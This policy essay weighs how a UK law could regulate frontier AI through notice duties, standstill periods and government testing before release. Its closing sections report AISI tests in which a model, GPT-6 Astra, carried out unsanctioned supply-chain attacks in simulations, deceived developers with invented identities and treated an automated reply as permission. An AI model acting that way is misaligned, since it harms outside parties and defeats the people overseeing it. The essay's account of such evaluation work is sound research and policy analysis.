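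*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any measure of a model's potential. This is hard to do in a legal definition because the customer often decides how long the model works on a problem, and with an open-weight model there is no upper limit. Testers can allow for inference more easily, by giving the model plenty of compute before judging what it can do.

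Developers can also get round the threshold through distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a larger one. The small model gains many of the larger one's abilities at much lower cost. New York's original law covered any model distilled from a frontier model, but the state removed that clause in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

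Training is also becoming more efficient. DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that a new base model matched V4-Pro's with far fewer active parameters. This reduces the compute needed for each training token, though the total also depends on how much text DeepSeek used. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that the returns to ever larger models are diminishing, so developers with much less money may eventually come close to the frontier. It warns that limits on compute may then fail to stop frontier abilities from spreading.

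A fixed threshold can therefore cover more and more old models while missing efficient new ones. Ansari still thinks compute is useful for identifying models that deserve a closer look, and this seems right. The UK could use the EU's figure of 10²⁵, let developers show that a particular model is not dangerous, and give the regulator power to designate models below that threshold. The UK would then have more cases to consider than California but would be less likely to miss a model like V4-Pro.

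### Regulating the company instead of the model

Some dangers depend more on the company than on any one model. A developer may protect its model weights badly, fail to monitor the AI agents its staff use, or ignore its own test results. A law that applied to the company could cover all these practices, however much compute was used to train its latest model. The company could not avoid the law by distilling a model or splitting up a training run.

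Revenue cannot be the only test of which companies the law covers. It would miss a laboratory with wealthy investors, which might train a frontier model before it has sold anything, and it would include a supermarket chain that has more than $500 million in revenue but does not train frontier models. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a concern that fixed thresholds create a "regulatory cliff", where duties increase suddenly once a company crosses a particular number. A developer with revenue just below $500 million, for example, might delay a sale until January to stay under the threshold.

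Spending on AI shows what a company is building better than revenue does. New York's original law covered companies that had spent more than $5 million in computing costs on one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The amended law replaced this with California's revenue test, which simplified compliance for companies that operate in both states but removed a measure that would have covered a well-funded start-up.

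The UK already regulates some technology companies individually. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority can designate firms with entrenched market power, but only if their turnover exceeds £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. It designated Apple and Google in October 2025. A frontier AI law would need much lower thresholds, but it could use the same method, with Parliament setting the minimum size and the regulator deciding which companies above it to cover.

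A UK law could use both a company test and a model test. The company test would determine who has continuing duties, such as securing weights and managing the risks of internal deployment, and the model test would determine which launches need a notice. If the company test were based on spending and the model test on compute, a high-spending laboratory would still have the continuing duties even if its model used too little compute to require a notice.

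### Updates, different versions, internal models and open weights

Statutory definitions that look clear can produce odd results. For example, a developer might give a released model more training that uses only 1% of the original compute but makes the model much better at hacking. Under EU guidelines, the developer's own later versions are "never a new model", according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The developer's existing duties continue, but the update does not count as putting a new model on the market. California requires a new public report for a "substantially modified" model, but developers define the threshold in their own safety frameworks.

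The EU has a different rule for changes made by another company. A customer that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute to modify it becomes the provider of a new model, with duties limited to the modification. Few customers would use that much. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically needs less than 1% of the compute of the initial training, and a customer may be able to remove a model's safeguards with even less. A UK law should therefore base its duties on what the change does. It could require a new notice from anyone who offers the public a version of a frontier model with a major safeguard removed, however little compute that took.

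Developers may also sell the same model in different versions. One might refuse requests for help with hacking, while another, sold to approved security companies, answers them. Both have the same compute figure and parameters, but they pose different risks. If the notice covered only the public version, testers would learn little about the more dangerous one. The law could treat them as one model and require the developer to list every version, with its safeguards and intended customers. Supplying a model to only a few customers should also count as a release, as it does in California, where "deploy" means making a model available to any third party for use. That definition excludes access mainly for developing or evaluating the model, so a company can bring in outside testers without triggering the duties that apply on release.

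Models used only inside the company that develops them are harder to cover. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research or prototyping before developers place them on the market. However, the Commission counts some internal uses as placing a model on the market, including processes essential to a service for others. A model that writes code for its own successor could be either excluded or covered. California avoids much of the problem because its definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has only started training a frontier model. Large developers must also summarise for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

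A UK law that applied only to models on sale in the UK would miss a model that a company in San Francisco kept in-house. Parliament could instead require any company that supplies a frontier model in the UK to tell the regulator about the serious risks of its unreleased models as well, as a condition of doing business in the UK. A developer could still refuse, but it would then be breaking that condition.

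A Chinese developer with no UK office might upload an open-weight model to a foreign website. In the EU, offering a model for download counts as placing it on the market, and the AI Act's exemptions for open-source models do not apply to those with systemic risk. The UK could write the same rule, but the developer might ignore it. The law would have more effect on British businesses that host the model or sell products built on it. The EU guidelines already take a similar approach, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. If a foreign developer has explicitly excluded EU use and another company builds the model into a product for the EU anyway, that company takes on the provider's duties.

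This approach could also discourage useful open releases. The Tony Blair Institute argued in 2024 that open release had significantly benefited research and innovation, and that restricting it would require strong evidence. A duty on British hosts is easier to justify if it applies only to models the regulator has designated as dangerous, so that a university does not need permission to run an ordinary open model.

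### Reaching developers abroad

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent is American. British officials can visit its offices, but they would have to rely on letters and cooperation to get documents from a developer with only a sales team in the UK. A law that depended on where research takes place would fall hardest on the company that does the most research in the UK, and would give it a reason to move staff abroad.

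It would be fairer to apply the main duties to companies that supply models in the UK. British law already requires foreign carmakers to meet British standards for the cars they sell here, without running their factories. Similarly, a developer would have to meet the law's conditions before offering a frontier model to British users, wherever it trained the model.

The definition of supply has to include more than direct sales. The Commission's definition covers access through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model), cloud services, downloads and products with the model built in. The EU requires foreign providers to appoint a representative there before they place a model on the market, so that officials have someone to contact. New York will require large frontier developers to file a statement naming certain owners and points of contact before they develop, deploy or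 operate a frontier model in the state.

American lawyers disagree slightly about how far the state laws reach. Crowell says they apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state. Cooley notes that New York's law expressly covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, but that California's has no territorial wording and California courts generally presume that state laws do not apply outside the state. A UK Act should state its reach explicitly to avoid similar disagreement.

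The UK's Online Safety Act applies to foreign services that have a significant number of UK users or target the UK market, and to some others that pose a material risk of significant harm to people in the UK. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The percentage matters because a company worth hundreds of billions of pounds might treat a fixed fine as a minor cost of launching early.

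But the regulator still has to collect the money. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for failing to respond to its requests for information. 4chan's lawyer said it would not pay, and the company had already sued Ofcom in an American court. OpenAI and Google have much more to lose in Britain than 4chan, but the publisher of a free open-weight model might also refuse to pay. In serious cases the Online Safety Act lets Ofcom ask a court to order payment companies or internet providers to withdraw their services. Such an order might stop sales of a model, but it would not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

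Ministers could also use government contracts to influence developers. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, expects the government to keep accelerating the use of AI in public services, including the NHS. Departments could buy only from developers that notify the government about new models and cooperate with tests. Ministers could impose this condition before a new regulator could start work, but it would not affect a company with no interest in public contracts. It would also become harder to enforce as public services came to depend on a supplier, since a hospital cannot easily switch off the system that arranges its appointments.

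Cloud companies could help enforce the law. Ansari describes proposals to make them check the identity of customers who develop advanced AI, keep records and verify what developers report. A British data centre might refuse to host a designated model until its developer has registered, or report a very large training run. Checking everyday use would be much harder because a cloud company may process millions of small automated requests. Monitoring them would also raise serious privacy concerns. A British customer can also use a model running in Virginia or Ireland without any computing in the UK. Duties on data centres are therefore most useful as a supplement to supply conditions.

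*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests a stronger measure, allowing only developers that accept regulation to obtain the latest AI chips. The UK could support this but could not impose it alone, because American companies design most of these chips and Taiwanese factories make them.

No UK law can prevent the misuse of models elsewhere, as the government pointed out when it rejected a shutdown power. Ritchie concedes that a virus made with an American model would not "stop at the UK border", but he gives a chatbot that is easily led into sexual conversations with children as an example of harm that national rules could prevent. A frontier AI law has to deal with both kinds of harm, but it can do much more about the second.

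### Would companies withhold their models or Washington retaliate?

The UK, with about 69 million people, is a valuable market but not an essential one, so a foreign developer that dislikes British rules could launch everywhere else and leave it out. British businesses would then have to use older models while their competitors used new ones. Security could also suffer. Ritchie notes that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. A British bank without access to a similar model might be slower to fix weaknesses that criminals abroad could find with one. Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, said that the UK "needs access" to models from around the world to protect itself and regulate properly, according to LBC's *The UK 'needs access' to US and Chinese AI models*.

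Companies have sometimes delayed or withheld products in the EU. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the UK and US in March 2023 but did not bring it to the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised questions. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU versions of its Llama models that could process images, and complained that regulation there was unpredictable. But both disputes were mainly about personal data rather than safety tests for frontier models.

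The AI Act is a closer comparison, but it does not yet provide much evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed its code of practice in 2025, which suggests that they planned to stay in the EU. Meta refused to sign, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported, but it must still comply with the Act, since the code is only one way to show compliance. The Commission gained the power to fine these companies in August 2026, so it is too early to know how they will respond to serious enforcement. The EU is also a much larger market than the UK, so companies may accept EU rules that they would resist in the UK.

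Partial withholding therefore seems more likely than a complete departure. A developer might launch in the UK a month late or leave out one feature. This would still matter, but a law could reduce the temptation by asking mostly for what companies already produce. Crowell reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law and published a governance framework designed to fit all three state laws. The framework shows that one set of documents can serve several governments, but it does not prove that OpenAI would stay in Britain, because an American company can hardly abandon California.

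Under SB 53, California can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to its own. New York does the same but requires a copy of each federal report at the same time. The UK could similarly let developers submit documents they had already given to the EU or California, adding anything else UK law requires. This would save developers work, but the British regulator would still make its own judgement about the model.

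Californian filings could meet only some of the UK's requirements. A Californian report cannot satisfy a UK rule about early access for testers, because California has no such rule. A developer would also have no Californian frontier filing to send for a model trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. The White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws, which could end these filings. The UK would do better to keep its list of accepted foreign documents in regulations, so that ministers can change it quickly.

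The US government's reaction is harder to predict than the companies'. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations, in his view, discriminated against American technology companies. That December the US barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the bloc's technology rules, from entering the country. Ministers cannot dismiss the risk of retaliation, and the US government could damage British access more than any single company could. But the EU kept its rules for the most powerful models when it amended the AI Act in July 2026.

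Avoiding legislation has not guaranteed access either. Ritchie describes how the US government blocked non-Americans from using Anthropic's Fable model after its release, when Britain had no frontier AI law. The White House also reportedly asked companies in the autumn to keep models from UK testers. Ritchie argues that a regulator would increase Britain's bargaining power with companies and other governments because ministers would have something to offer. This is plausible only if Britain could tolerate losing a model for a while. If hospitals, banks and ministries all depended on a model, its developer would know that the regulator was unlikely to keep it off the market.

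The objection that companies would withhold models from Britain is much weaker against a duty to send documents than against a power to block a launch. A company that has already written a safety report for the EU has little reason to give up its British customers to avoid sending the British regulator a copy. It might withhold a new model if the regulator could delay the launch for months while competitors sold theirs.

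## Notifying the government before release

A duty to notify places little burden on a developer that can send the documents on launch day, but much more on one that must wait for an answer before releasing its model. People call both arrangements notification, so a UK bill would have to state what a developer may do after filing its notice and what happens if the government doesn't reply.

### Notice, standstill or decision

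Under the lightest version, the developer only has to notify the authority and does not need to wait for a reply before releasing the model. The notice can still help officials prepare. If a new model is unusually good at breaking into networks, they could ask AISI to examine it and warn banks and hospitals to fix their weakest systems.

A standstill period requires the developer to wait for a set time after notifying the authority. If the authority does not respond in that time, the developer may launch. Large American mergers work roughly this way under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act. The companies notify the government, usually wait 30 days, and may then complete the deal unless the government persuades a court to stop it. If officials cannot go to court or issue an order, they can use a standstill only to persuade the developer or prepare for the launch.

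In the strongest version, the notice starts a review, after which the regulator decides whether the developer can release the model. The law then needs a rule for when the regulator misses its deadline. UK financial services law requires a buyer to get the regulator's approval before taking control of a bank, but treats the purchase as approved if the deadline passes without a decision. A frontier AI law could do the same, or it could make the developer wait until the regulator decides, which is prior approval in the strict sense.

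Whether silence counts as consent or refusal matters most when the regulator is busy. Suppose three developers file in the same week and the regulator has enough specialists to examine two models. The third model would go on sale unexamined if silence counts as consent, or be kept off the market by a staff shortage, however safe it is, if silence counts as refusal. A reasonable compromise is to treat silence as consent but let the regulator extend the review period once, with written reasons. The developer would then know the longest possible wait, and the regulator could concentrate on the most worrying model.

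### The EU's early notice and late report

The EU asks for information in two stages. The European Commission's *Article 52* page sets out the procedure for the first. Suppose a developer hoping to launch a model on 1 June 2027 realises on 1 February, during training, that the model will exceed the EU's compute threshold. It must notify the Commission without delay, and by 15 February at the latest, with information showing that the model meets the threshold. According to Recital 112 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the deadline can fall before training ends.

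If the Commission rejects a developer's argument that its model poses no systemic risk, the duties for the most powerful models apply. Article 52 of the EU AI Act sets no deadline for the Commission's decision and doesn't require the developer to delay release while waiting for it. If a developer fails to notify the Commission about a model, the Commission can designate the model once it finds out. A developer that wants a designation reconsidered must wait at least six months and give new reasons.

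This first notice settles the model's legal status but gives officials little information about its dangers. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) describes a Model Report that provides the details. Developers that sign the Code must finalise their safety framework within four weeks of the Article 52 notice, and at least two weeks before launch. They then have five business days to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In the example, if the developer notified on 15 February, it would have to finalise the framework by 15 March and give it to the AI Office by 22 March.

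The Model Report is not due until launch day. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send the report up to 15 business days later, which in the example means by 22 June. To use this extension, it must first send an interim report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and how the model changes the wider risk landscape.

Officials could therefore know about a model for three and a half months but receive the full account of its safety only three weeks after customers start using it. That is too late for an open-weight model, which the developer cannot recall. A UK law that adopted the EU's documents should require them earlier, at least for these models.

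It is hard to tell how well developers comply, because they send their notices and Model Reports to officials and outsiders cannot easily count the missing ones. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, which may help journalists and researchers notice a gap, but it does not show whether a notice arrived on time. The Commission's detailed rules for examining models and running cases that may lead to fines took effect only on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

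A related EU duty requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found that 20 summaries were missing and that the 39 it assessed rarely explained how developers kept copyrighted material out of their data. This is only indirect evidence about Article 52, because the summaries cover many models that are less powerful and developers facing copyright lawsuits have their own reasons to write vaguely. But it suggests that a regulator needs staff to chase late documents and send back poor ones.

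### The US rule that lasted fifteen months

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, used the 1950 Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models tell the federal government about their training plans, the measures protecting their model weights and the results of safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that developers report each quarter on training they planned for the next six months. The duty was only to give notice, so developers did not have to wait for a reply before training or releasing a model.

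President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalised its proposal. The law firm Linklaters read this as a sign that he wanted a lighter approach (*New U.S. AI Executive Order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*). In June 2026, however, he signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an order that invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before they release them to other "trusted partners". It states that nothing in that part authorises a compulsory licence or preclearance for new models.

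Trump's new arrangement only partly resembles Biden's compulsory one, which he had revoked, although PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) described the two as closely alike. Biden's order required information, some of it before training began, while Trump's offers officials the model itself shortly before release. The new window also closes when the first trusted partners get the model, which may be weeks before the public does. The White House finalised the details in August 2026 but had not published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

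The main lesson for the UK from this history is that the duty to notify should be in the Act itself. The duty Biden imposed depended on an executive order, so his successor could remove it on his first day in office. British ministers could not repeal an Act without Parliament. The list of required documents, like the compute threshold, can go in regulations.

### How the UK already vets takeovers

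Under the UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021, a buyer must notify the government and wait for clearance before taking a large enough stake in a company in certain sensitive fields, including AI. Officials can reject an incomplete notification form. Once they accept a form, the minister has 30 working days to clear the deal or "call it in" for a full assessment.

The minister has to answer within that time, but the Act has no rule that approves a deal automatically if the minister doesn't. A full assessment can take another 30 working days, with an extension of 45 more. The whole process can therefore take 105 working days, or 21 weeks, and longer if the buyer and the minister agree. Most buyers never reach a full assessment, because ministers call in only about one in twenty notified deals.

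If a buyer completes a notifiable deal without approval, the deal is void. The buyer may also face prosecution or a fine of up to 5% of its worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is higher. The threat of a void deal works well for share purchases because the buyer wants secure ownership, and its lawyers and lenders will refuse to proceed without clearance.

Treating a release as legally void because the developer failed to notify the government would work badly for AI models. A court can declare a share sale void, but voiding a model's release would not erase what people had learned from it or the copies on their computers. Voiding the developer's contracts could also hurt its customers. For example, a hospital that had bought the model in good faith might lose its right to technical support or compensation. It would be better to keep the contracts valid and penalise the developer.

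Other parts of the 2021 Act would transfer more easily to a frontier AI law. The waiting period starts only when officials accept the notice, so a buyer cannot start it with an incomplete form. A frontier law would need a short deadline for accepting a notice, perhaps three working days, because officials could otherwise extend the wait by repeatedly asking for small corrections. Ministers can also reopen a clearance based on false information. Anyone materially affected by a void deal can apply for approval afterwards, and a similar route for late notices would give a developer that had misjudged its training compute a reason to come forward.

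### What the notice should contain

The UK government has already drafted much of the list in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), written for the Bletchley summit. It described the information that developers might share before training, during training and at deployment. It offered a range of voluntary practices and was explicitly not a set of requirements. Together with the EU Code, it suggests a notice with six parts.

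| Part | What the developer would supply | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|
| Model identity | Name, version, training compute, relation to earlier models, and every version planned for release | Name, version and general description |
| Capability results | Scores on tests for hacking, biological weapons and unsupervised action, with the methods used and the tests not run | Summary scores, without methods that would help someone misuse the model |
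| Safeguards | Refusals, filters and monitoring, with evidence of how often they fail | General description |
| Release plan | Dates, first customers, countries, tools the model can use, and whether anyone can download the weights | The plan, once the developer has announced it |
| Security | Who can reach the weights and how the company protects them from theft | The security standard the company follows |
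| Known failures | Safeguards that testers bypassed, accidents during development and unresolved staff warnings | Limitations that users need to know about |

These answers would be much more useful if they included two details covered by the Code. Under the Code, developers should provide reports from independent evaluators or explain why they did not need any. They should also state the conditions under which their argument for accepting the risks would no longer hold. For example, a developer might write that its biological safeguards are adequate as long as a named filter blocks 99% of test requests. If the filter later blocked only 90%, the regulator could see at once that the original argument had failed.

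The Code also requires a description of how the developer intends the model to behave, as *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* explains. This description would help investigators after an accident. If an AI agent deleted a hospital's appointment records, they could check whether the developer had intended agents to ask before deleting anything.

Known failures are the part of a notification that developers will least want to write down, and the most sensitive to store. A regulator that held records of the unfixed weaknesses in every frontier model would be an obvious target for hostile states, so it should hold no more detail than it needs. For example, a developer could report that testers bypassed a filter in 12 of 200 attempts, and let inspectors read the successful prompts on the developer's own computers.

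The 2023 government document proposed giving officials the full information and publishing a version without commercial secrets or details that would help attackers. A UK Act could put this into law by barring disclosure of the sensitive parts, including under freedom of information requests, while letting the regulator share them with AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre. Officials would also need rules on share dealing, because the launch date of a major model could affect a listed company's share price.

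US secrecy law could leave gaps in the notice. Trump's order created a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and allows the government to share results with developers. A developer might therefore know something important about its model that US law forbids it to tell the UK government. The EU Code allows redactions that national security law requires. A UK law would probably have to do the same, but it could require developers to mark each redaction where they lawfully can, so that AISI knows which tests to run itself.

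### When the duty should start

Notice at the start of training gives the authority the most warning. At that stage the developer can disclose the planned computing power, where the chips are, and how smaller versions of the model performed. A short form is enough, because the finished model's abilities are still unknown and the developer may abandon the run. No waiting period is needed, since delaying training would be costly and give officials little to examine.

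First internal use is a better trigger for the dangers that AISI's directors described in their November letter, but it is hard to define. Staff try out unfinished versions throughout training, so a duty that began with an engineer's first question would produce hundreds of useless notices. The duty should begin when staff use the model for work other than testing it, or when the model gains access to the company's code or computer systems. The developer could then have five working days to notify the regulator. For example, if a laboratory let 200 copies of an unreleased model write the software for its successor, the regulator would learn of it within five working days, perhaps months before a launch.

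Notifying the authority a fixed number of days before release gives it the best evidence, because the model and its safeguards are nearly finished by then. The days should be counted back from the first release to any outside customer, even if general release comes much later.

The developer will keep working on the model during the waiting period. If every change restarted the period, an engineer who found a better filter on day 25 would have a reason to leave it out. Changes that only strengthen safeguards should therefore not restart it, but a new ability should if it is serious enough to undermine the original test results.

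Developers should give a short notice before training, another at first internal use and a full notice before release, because no single trigger serves all three purposes. The UK government suggested a similar sequence in 2023, and also suggested that developers tell officials whenever a model reaches one of the developer's own risk thresholds. This last trigger is valuable because it is tied directly to the danger, but it depends on developers testing their models honestly.

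### What a six-week wait would cost

A frontier law could copy the takeover rules and make developers wait 30 working days, which is six weeks, or slightly longer around bank holidays. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found in 2026 that models topping its capabilities index stayed there for a median of about seven weeks. In the median case, a finished model that waited six weeks while rivals launched without delay would have about a week left at the top, and a model with a shorter lead might never be the best one on sale.

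The original draft of Trump's order proposed a voluntary window of up to 90 days and companies wanted 14, before the White House settled on 30, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*.

| Wait | Length in weeks | Share of a seven-week lead |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, the companies' request | 2.0 | 29% |
| 30 days, the signed order | 4.3 | 61% |
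| 30 working days, the first review of a UK takeover | 6.0 | 86% |
| 90 days, the original US draft | 12.9 | 184% |
| 105 working days, a UK takeover review with its extension | 21.0 | 300% |

These percentages overstate what the developer would lose under a rule that applied only in Britain. The developer could still launch in America on the first day and keep its lead there. If its rivals faced the same wait in Britain, they would also launch there six weeks late, so the order of launches would not change. The developer would lose six weeks of British sales of the new model, though sales of its old one would partly offset this.

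British users would be more affected, because they would always be six weeks behind. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Only 7% reached the UK later than the US or not at all, compared with 11% for the EU. British users never had to wait for the model at the top of Epoch's index. A six-week standstill with no way to file early could make delays normal for these top models, which have so far arrived on time.

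The same report tentatively named regulation as the main cause of 56 of 68 delays. Data protection law was the biggest problem, and there was no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had delayed anything. This is mildly encouraging for a notice-only duty, since the Act's rules for these models had applied for ten of the months studied. However, the Commission could not yet enforce those rules during the study period, and the findings don't show what effect a standstill would have, because the Act does not impose one.

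Delaying a release can also make people less safe, because British banks and other defenders would be slower to fix software flaws. Trump's order deals with this by having developers and officials choose trusted partners for early access, partly to protect critical infrastructure. A UK standstill could let the developer give the model to the National Cyber Security Centre and approved defenders of essential services while everyone else waits.

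### Reducing the delay

Early filing would save the most time. Suppose a developer needs four weeks after training for safety tests and launch preparations. If it files only after finishing these, a six-week standstill delays the launch until week ten. If it can file a preliminary notice on the day training ends, the two periods overlap and it can launch in week six. The law would then add two weeks instead of six, or no time at all if the standstill were 20 working days.

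Early results may turn out to be wrong, so the developer should send its final results at least a week before launch. The regulator could extend the standstill if the final results were much more worrying than the early ones. It should also be able to end the 20-day standstill early, such as when a new model is barely more capable than one already on sale and has the same safeguards.

Minor updates would need only a short form. The developer would describe the change, state why the earlier test results still apply, and release the update the same day. The Code gives a useful list of changes that may be more than minor, including further training, access to new tools and more computing power when the model runs.

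Small changes can add up, though. If ten updates each raise a model's success rate on a hacking test by two percentage points, a model that started at 10% ends at 30%, even though no single update looks important. The regulator should compare each update with the last version for which it received a full notice. The Code also requires developers to refresh the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, is about to be replaced or meets the Code's test for being similarly safe. A UK law could add the same rule.

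Urgent security fixes should need no advance notice. If a developer discovers on a Saturday that a simple phrase switches off a model's biological safeguards, it should repair the model immediately and tell the regulator by Tuesday. The exemption should cover only the repair, or a return to an earlier version that the developer has already notified the regulator about. Otherwise a company could add a new feature to a security patch and avoid the notice period.

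## Government access to models and testing before release

The test results in a notice come from the developer, which has a commercial interest in launching. To check them, officials need access to the model. AISI already tests models with developers' consent, and its work suggests what a legal right of access could achieve and what testers still wouldn't know.

### How AISI tests a model

AISI and the developer first have to agree which version the testers will get, for how long and on what terms. The developer can keep the model on its own servers and let the testers use it through a private connection, so it doesn't have to hand over the weights.

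The testers then turn a general worry, such as whether a model could help a criminal break into a company, into a task they can score. AISI does this with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In a typical task, an AI agent works alone over many steps to find a protected piece of data, known as a flag, hidden in the network. Each attempt, or run, ends in success or failure. One AISI exercise compared an existing range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs.

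AISI's first published results, from May 2024, covered hacking, chemistry and biology, the ability to act without supervision, and the strength of safeguards, according to its *Fourth progress report*. These subjects need different kinds of tests. For example, testers can't let a volunteer make a pathogen to see whether a model's instructions work, so they may ask specialists to grade its written answers instead.

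A model may score badly because of a flaw in the test. If an agent fails because it couldn't install a common hacking program, the testers learn very little about what the model can do. They therefore try to draw out all of the model's abilities, which researchers call elicitation. They give it better tools, reword the instructions, and let it reason for longer or try again. In one test that OpenAI described, AISI gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools and work more like a human attacker. It also switched off the model's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally detect and block hacking.

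Afterwards the testers read the transcripts, because a model may have succeeded through a loophole in the test range or failed because a computer crashed. Then they report to the developer. If AISI has found a phrase that gets past a safeguard against biological misuse, for example, the developer can fix the safeguard and ask AISI to attack it again.

### Levels of access

What a tester can establish depends heavily on what the developer provides.

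| Access | What the tester can do | What this can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send requests, as a customer would | Whether the version on sale helps with a dangerous task, and how hard its safeguards are to defeat | Whether a refusal hides a dangerous ability |
| Safeguards removed | Send the same requests to a version that does not block them | What the model is able to do | How well the safeguards on sale work |
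| Internal reasoning | Read the text the model produces while working towards an answer | Whether a failure was an error or a refusal, and whether the model noted that it was in a test | Anything that influenced the answer but does not appear in the text |
| Weights | Run, retrain and examine the model directly | What a thief, or someone who downloaded the model, could turn it into | How the developer tests and monitors it |
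| Documents and staff | Read test records and question engineers | Which tests the developer ran, on which version, and what went wrong | Abilities that the developer never looked for |

Testers need both of the first two levels of access. A model that refuses a hundred requests for help with hacking may be unable to hack, or it may be able to but have safeguards that one clever phrase would bypass. Tests without safeguards measure the ability, and tests with them show how much work a criminal would need to do to use it.

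"Safeguards removed" can also mean either that the developer has switched off only the classifiers or that it has removed the refusals the model learned in training as well, which may require a separately trained version. A developer that had switched off only the classifiers could therefore truthfully say that it had removed a safeguard, even if the model still refused much of what the testers asked.

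Access to weights is the most sensitive kind, because a stolen copy could spread as freely as an open-weight model. Testers could work on the developer's premises, so they rarely need to take a copy away. AISI can download an open-weight model after release, but needs the developer's cooperation to test it earlier. Access to documents and staff matters just as much to private auditors, who need it to check a developer's promises.

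### What AISI has found

The Last Ones, one of AISI's ranges, requires an agent to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts. A later version finished 6 of 10, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, a secondary account that marks the figure as "reported". According to the same account, Mythos succeeded in about three in ten attempts at Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no frontier model had completed before.

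AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no route planted for the agent to find, and its network had been through a security design review, according to the abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The testers disabled the models' cyber safeguards.

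AISI published the results on 1 December. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, and an unrelated fault cut short its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

However, AISI misconfigured the test, which gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, though no login credentials, according to the researchers quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The test is therefore good evidence of what these models can do once inside a network, but much weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately. A real attacker would also have to get past the safeguards on the public version and any security team watching the network.

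Even so, the results were useful to people who had no power over OpenAI. Engadget reports that the National Cyber Security Centre called them "a significant step up in cyber-capability" and advised organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

In September, AISI tested what GPT-6 Astra would do without permission. Several AI systems had recently attacked real targets during cyber evaluations, and AISI wanted to know whether Astra might do the same. The researchers used a tool called Petri, in which other language models simulate the computers and people that the agent deals with. For instance, Astra could send a malicious file to a software project and receive a realistic reply, although neither the project nor its developers existed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the researchers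 ran the tests before the model's public release, with its cyber classifiers switched off.

Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets.

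Astra often requested permission before attacking, which neither older model did. It received an automated reply with the instruction to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when its reasoning described the reply as probably automated. Testers without access to that reasoning would have seen a polite request followed by an attack, and might have attributed the attack to a misunderstanding.

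OpenAI's own results for the same model were much more favourable. It reported that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI's and AISI's findings can both be true, because ordinary coding work gives a model fewer opportunities to misbehave than a hacking exercise with the filters off. But a regulator that had read only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that Astra was safer than its predecessor, without learning that it was more likely to attack outsiders in some circumstances. This is the best argument in AISI's published work for having someone other than the developer choose the tests.

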